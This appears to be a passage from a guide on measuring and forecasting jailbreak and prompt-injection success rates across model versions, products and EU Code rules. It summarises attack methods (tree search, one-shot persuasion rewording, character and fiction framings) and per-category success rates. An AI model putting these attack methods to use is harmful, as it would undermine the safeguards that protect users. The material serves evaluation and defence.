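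Suppose a researcher gives a model a prompt that asks for the name of a fruit. In March the model answers "apple" in 60 of 100 replies, and in September in 40 of 100. She can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. She pools all 200 replies and splits them at random into two groups of 100, thousands of times. If the model hasn't changed, the real split should look like one of these random ones. Only about 0.7% of the random splits would show a difference of 20 or more, so the model or its settings have probably changed. For longer replies, she can measure how similar the texts are instead of counting a single word.

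Such a test is easy to run because it can use harmless prompts and needs no judge of harmfulness. It is also often more sensitive than repeating the attacks, since a new snapshot may word all its responses differently while its attack success rate changes by only a few points. An evaluator who runs the test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, so she needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

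The result only shows that something has changed. The cause could be a new snapshot, a new system prompt or lower-precision weights, and the attack success rate may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The test can also miss a change that matters, such as a new filter that acts only on harmful requests and leaves replies about fruit unchanged. The evaluator should therefore include some harmful requests and known attacks among her prompts, and repeat the full attack test whenever the pattern of replies changes.

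### The model's rate and the product's rate

Anthropic's browser test of 129 scenarios shows why a model and a product can need separate attack success rates. Anthropic ran every model in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, first without added safeguards and then with auto mode. Auto mode uses probes to check incoming material for malicious instructions and a classifier to block dangerous actions.

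| Model, with reasoning on | Without added safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts; 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts; 1 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% of attempts; 9 of 129 scenarios | No successes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% of attempts; 71 of 129 scenarios | No successes |

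The rates without safeguards are the right ones for judging whether the model itself has improved. They show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The auto mode results could not have shown this, because one scenario compared with none is not evidence of a difference between the models. The rates without safeguards are also more relevant to a developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without similar safeguards, although that developer's software may produce a different rate.

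The second column is the relevant one for someone who uses Cowork with auto mode on. Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 without auto mode, but no attacks succeeded against either model with it on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and attackers who study auto mode may find ways around it.

Neither column describes Cowork with auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, so none of its users use the model without them, but Anthropic didn't report a rate with only the probes running. The coding test doesn't provide a reliable substitute, because the probes' effect varied even within that test. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5 with reasoning on, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5.

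People can easily credit the model with the product's result. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits the model, though the article explains that the attack success rate of zero depends on auto mode.

Some products use a second model. Anthropic describes a version of Opus 5 in which safety classifiers can pass a conversation to the older Opus 4.8. It found this combination slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of behaviour, but considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. An attack success rate measured on Opus 5 alone wouldn't apply to the combined system.

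A provider may also fix a problem in one product but not in the model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, and left changes to training for future models. A developer who uses the same model with a different system prompt may not get that protection.

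### Testing the product directly

The alternative is to test the finished product as users meet it. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots this way over four days in November 2025. It used the public interfaces with default settings and a new conversation for each of 90 prompts. The prompts were requests for false claims on six health topics, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Thirty were plain requests, 30 used a character and 30 used a fictional setting. Two reviewers counted a reply as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer, and they agreed on every reply.

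| Product and model | Plain request | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

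These results include the effects of whatever system prompts and filters the companies had in place, so they are more useful to a public health agency than rates for models tested without them. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both use OpenAI models, yet one produced no disinformation and the other produced it in 60 of 90 cases. The two models weren't identical, so the products' safeguards may not explain the whole difference. But a reader who knew only that both products used a GPT-5 model could not have predicted the difference.

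An evaluator who tests the product loses much of her control over the test. She can't choose the model snapshot or the sampling settings, and she can't tell whether the model or a filter refused. She also can't keep the old version to test again later. In this study, one person submitted the prompts, and each count is based on only 30 replies.

This makes changes over time hard to explain. Modi and colleagues reused prompts from a 2023 study and found that ChatGPT and Gemini had both improved on the plain requests. But the models had changed, and the safeguards around them very likely had too. Some of the hosts were also different. The 2023 study reached Claude through Poe and Llama through HuggingChat, while the new one used claude.ai and Meta's own site. Copilot apparently got worse, but the paper is inconsistent about how it performed in 2023. According to the results section, Copilot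 rejected every plain request that year, but the introduction lists it among the products that frequently produced disinformation.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost control by sending the same prompts to the model through the developer interface on the same day, without a system prompt. If the product refuses and the bare model complies, the protection probably comes from the product's instructions or filters, so a developer who builds on the same model may not have it.

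## Whether one version's rate predicts the next version's

An attack success rate can serve as a baseline for comparing versions of a model or for forecasting a later version's rate. An evaluator who has tested both the March and September versions is comparing two measured rates. A company that has only the September rate and must decide now about a version due in January is forecasting, because nobody has attacked that version yet. The checks described so far help less with forecasts than with comparisons, because even a valid and precise September rate describes only the September version.

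The forecast also has a wider margin of error. The confidence interval for the September rate allows only for sampling error, but a forecast for January must also allow for how much the rate usually changes between versions:

variance of forecast error = sampling variance of the old rate + variance of the change between versions

Testing more prompts in September reduces the first term but not the second. To estimate the second term, the evaluator needs results from earlier versions tested the same way, and three versions give her only two changes.

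The simplest forecast is that the rate will stay the same. It assumes that the next round of training won't undo what the last one achieved, that the model will be used with the same filters and instructions, and that attackers won't improve. A developer can check the filters before release but can't control whether attackers improve. Davies said in December 2025 that whenever defenders had made progress, his team at the UK AI Security Institute had come up with more sophisticated attacks.

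### Three Anthropic models under the same two attacks

A study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), shows how far off such a forecast could be. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, with two automated attacks on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. In tree search, an attacker model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewords the request once, without seeing any reply. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one per goal for each attack, with a whole tree search counted as one attempt.

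A scoring model flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. The panel could remove false positives but couldn't add back successes that the scoring model had missed, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
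|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

A forecaster who had seen only the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would have predicted 2.72% for Fable 5.1 if he expected no change, or about 1.3% if he expected the rate to halve again. The measured rate was 8.19%, three times the first forecast and six times the second. There were too many attempts for chance to explain the gap.

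Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced two other kinds of attack. Simple disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in at most 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. An attack that repeatedly refines one prompt succeeded far more often, but on the two models it covered different parts of the goal set. When testing Fable 5.1, Franco abandoned this attack because of the cost.

The overall rates hide large differences between categories. The table below gives five of the ten, with some rates calculated from the study's counts.

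| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
| Ethical and social | 5.47% | 4.40% | 12.60% |
| Information and politics | 3.46% | 3.84% | 7.21% |

Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models in seven categories but had the lowest attack success rate for child safety, with two fewer successful attacks than the next best model. Franco writes that Fable 5 did best in the other nine categories, but by the study's counts it did best in eight. Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead on information and politics, with 37 successful attacks to Fable 5's 41.

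The models also differed in how often they replied. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low attack success rate. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded almost equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to answer, but that its resistance to persuasion was real.

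The same figures show that Fable 5.1's rate rose partly because it answered more attempts. A model's rate is the share of attempts it answers multiplied by the success rate among those answers. If Fable 5.1 had answered the same share of tree-search attempts as Fable 5, its rate would have been about 6.2% instead of 8.75%, so more than half of the rise under tree search came from answering more often. For persuasion, the same calculation gives 5.8% instead of 7.63%, so most of that rise came from a higher success rate among the answers.

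The answered-only rates need some care because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous prompts unanswered, its rate on the rest is weak evidence of how it would have handled them. An empty reply might also come from a filter or a failed call. The rate over all attempts is better for a customer who wants to know how often an attacker gets harmful help, since an empty reply gives the attacker nothing.

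### The change of attacker

Part of the rise in Fable 5.1's rate may come from a change in the test. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later. The first round used a version of Qwen3-32B altered not to refuse as the attacker. The second used a similarly altered Qwen3.8-27B, because the older model was no longer the strongest available. The scorer that guides tree search also changed, from Qwen3.7 Max to the attacker model itself. In the notation used earlier, the study measures R(Fable 5.1, new) and R(Fable 5, old), but not R(Fable 5, new).

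Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole gap. One is that a stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas the rise was far larger for persuasion. The limitations section puts the gap at 16 times for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered attempts, but the study's results show an eighteenfold rise for persuasion (fourteenfold among answered attempts) and a rise from 9.74% to 12.07% for tree search. The assumption that both attacks should benefit equally is also doubtful. A stronger attacker may gain most when it has only one chance to persuade, because tree search gives a weaker attacker more tries.

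Another reason is that the tree-search rate for child safety fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Fable 5.1 may well have improved there, but the new scorer could also have guided the search less well. Either way, the fall doesn't show what caused the rises in other categories. Successful persuasion attacks on child safety also rose from 1 to 34, which offset nearly all of the fall.

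The two attackers may differ in skill even though, as Franco notes, they are similar in size and both derive from Qwen models. The switch happened because stronger models had become available.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is unaffected because both faced the same attacker, scorer and judges. Fable 5 also had the lowest attack success rate of the three models, regardless of how many judges had to agree. It therefore resisted these two attacks better than Opus 4.8.

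For Fable 5.1, Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Defending the direction is reasonable for persuasion, because the new attacker would have had to be about 18 times as effective to account for the whole rise. But the rise under tree search is small enough that the new attacker and scorer might explain it.

The claim that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Opus 4.8 is less certain. If one or two judges were enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 would have the higher rate (10.39% against 9.91% with one judge). Fable 5.1 has the higher rate only when at least three judges must agree. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the others rated between 58% and 67% harmful, so the four-judge rule often required all the other judges to agree.

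Franco says that rerunning Fable 5 under the newer attacker would settle the question, and that nobody has done so. The persuasion half of the rerun would take little effort, because that attack doesn't use the target's replies and an evaluator could send Fable 5 the same prompts used in the Fable 5.1 round. She would have to run tree search again with the new attacker and scorer. To rank all three models, she would also need to rerun Opus 4.8.

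The 2.72% rate for Fable 5 may be out of date even though the model hasn't changed, since attackers can use the newer Qwen model against it too. A customer who stays on Fable 5 to avoid the 8.19% rate is relying on a figure that a weaker attacker may have produced.

### Capability and investment as predictors

A forecaster could look for a better predictor of the attack success rate than the previous version's rate. Capability is an obvious candidate, and Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand an attacker's intentions well enough to resist. He compared models' robustness in a competition run with Gray Swan against their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust.

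The published summary of his talk gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit on capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's capability would therefore improve a forecast of its attack success rate only slightly. If models' rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, a forecast that used capability would still typically miss by 10 × √(1 − 0.097), or about 9.5 points.

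The figure compares different models in one competition, so it can't show what happens when one developer makes its own model more capable while keeping the safety training the same. The talk also doesn't give the number of models compared. The figure is still good evidence against assuming that a more capable successor will be harder to attack.

Davies credits most of the improvement to targeted investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. That fits with his team needing much longer to jailbreak a model for biological misuse than for other harmful content. It also suggests forecasting each type of harm separately. If a developer adds a new classifier for biological requests, one would expect the rate for those requests to fall, but not the rate for fraud.

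Outsiders rarely know what a developer has worked on before a release. Franco reads the fall in child-safety successes under tree search as evidence that targeted repairs work, but the study doesn't include information about what Anthropic changed. Repairs in one area may also coincide with losses in another. For example, persuasion's success rate on criminal and economic goals rose from 0.5% with Fable 5 to 15.7% with Fable 5.1.

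### Prediction from a model's behaviour

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a model's attack success rate from how closely its replies resemble those of models that someone has already tested. They used 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. A separate program turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between models A and B is then:

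distance = √(average over prompts of the squared distance between A's and B's mean embeddings)

These distances place the models on a map with eight dimensions. The evaluator sends a few prompts to a new model, finds its place on the map, and predicts its rate from the known rates of the models around it. She can combine this with the new model's results on the same few prompts:

forecast = α × success rate on the few prompts + (1 − α) × prediction from the map

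The best weight α depends on how many prompts the evaluator uses. In the forecast, the result of testing the model directly had an average weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50 prompts.

Helm and colleagues repeatedly split the models at random into 50 with known rates and 29 to predict. With five prompts, the combined forecast beat the average rate of other models from the same provider, the study's nearest equivalent to relying on a developer's past results. With 50 prompts, it also identified the most vulnerable quarter of models well, scoring 0.94 on a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing models on the map as a typical category of harmful ones, so an evaluator might get a first estimate without sending any harmful requests.

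The method is useful for deciding which of many models to test first, but it can't forecast an unreleased version's rate, because the evaluator needs access to the new model to send it prompts. The random splits also make the task easier than real forecasting, because the data used to predict an older model's rate may include the rates of that model's successors. A fairer test would use only models released before a certain date to predict the rates of those released after it.

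The method is also too imprecise to compare closely related models. With five prompts, its best version, which added a third estimate based on prompt difficulty, was off by an average of 10.8 percentage points when a keyword search judged the replies. The three Anthropic models in the AI4I study differed by at most 5.5 points. The method predicts success rates for fixed, single-message attacks, so a low prediction is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

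### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for when a developer may rely on an earlier model's assessment. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

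A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models.
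- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise from the new model. Its scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The two models must have no known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

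The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, describes a typical case in which a developer trains three models of different sizes together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others. This makes sense for risks that grow with capability, but a less capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. For example, the three GPT-5.6 variants in Anthropic's stored-injection test had very different attack success rates.

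### Whether an inherited rate would be enough

An old attack success rate can support the claim that the reference model is safe. If that claim depends on safeguards, the full assessment must examine how well they withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. But a model released before July 2025 can qualify as the reference model without that assessment, so it may have no attack success rate.

The benchmark condition requires the new model's own scores, so a developer couldn't meet it by reusing an earlier model's attack success rate. The official text doesn't specify what the benchmarks should measure, but its exception for minor gains in capability suggests that they are mainly capability tests. A web version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers explicitly to general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A developer could therefore meet the condition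 without measuring an attack success rate.

The condition about known differences covers only the differences a developer knows about, so a developer who doesn't attack the new model could meet it without discovering that the model's safeguards have become weaker. Developers would be most tempted to reuse the old rate under this condition, because they could argue that the new model has the same filters and similar safety training. The safety margin and the reference to other reasonable grounds limit this problem but don't remove it.

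In the AI4I results, successes on cybersecurity goals rose from 4 in 1,450 attempts on Fable 5 to 17 in 1,450 on Fable 5.1. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a material increase in risk, and the change of attacker makes the rise hard to interpret. Still, a developer who knew of the rise would have to explain why it didn't matter before calling the newer model similarly safe on cyber risk.

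If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer can skip independent external evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer must still assess the new model before release, justify the comparison to the AI Office and use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

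Samwald and colleagues allow developers to reuse parts of a model's previous assessments that are still appropriate, which mainly helps with changes to the same model. Developers must update the report when further training or new tools materially change the model, or when new developments seriously undermine the earlier tests. A much stronger attack could be such a development, so an old attack success rate can stop being acceptable evidence even for the model it was measured on.

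The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks when assessing systemic risk. For similarly safe models, this could mean requiring a newly measured attack success rate alongside the capability scores, which would close much of the gap left by the word "known".

### Relying on the old rate or testing again

The main argument for relying on earlier results is that testing every version takes a lot of work. A full test can take thousands of prompts, and Helm and colleagues point out that every new system prompt or round of fine-tuning creates another configuration to test. The EU Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, which is a long time to hold back an update that fixes a security flaw. Many updates are small, and repeating every test after a change to the date format in a system prompt would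 take experts away from more useful work.

It is hard to know which updates are small. Fable 5.1 is numbered as a minor update to Fable 5, yet persuasion succeeded far more often against 5.1 than against 5. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already shown that an update can weaken protection. Missing a regression is also worse than running an unnecessary test, because the test wastes money while the regression exposes every customer who upgrades. Franco concludes that it isn't safe to carry over the last release's assessment, even for a point release.

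A company can use the old rate without relying on it completely. Suppose the old version's rate was 10%, and past versions suggest that rates typically change by 5 points between releases. Without a test, the company's forecast for the new version is 10%, give or take about 10 points. It then runs 100 prompts and 20 succeed, a result with a standard error of 4 points. Weighting each figure by its precision gives the new test a weight of:

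5² ÷ (5² + 4²) = 61%

The combined estimate is about 16%, give or take 6 points. It leaves out the sampling error in the old rate and assumes that the attacks and the judge haven't changed. But even a small test is worth running, because it moves the estimate by 6 points and gives the company good reason to pay for a larger test.

The company should run the small test on every release, because rules such as Cisco's threshold for holding a release need a measurement of the new version. It can save the expensive adaptive attacks for releases where the training, tools or safeguards have changed, or where the small test shows a rise.

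An evaluator should spread a small test over all the types of harm it cares about, because the weakest area can change from one version to the next. In the AI4I study, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often in phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded most often in misinformation, at 21.7%. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.1 only in those two areas would have missed psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time.
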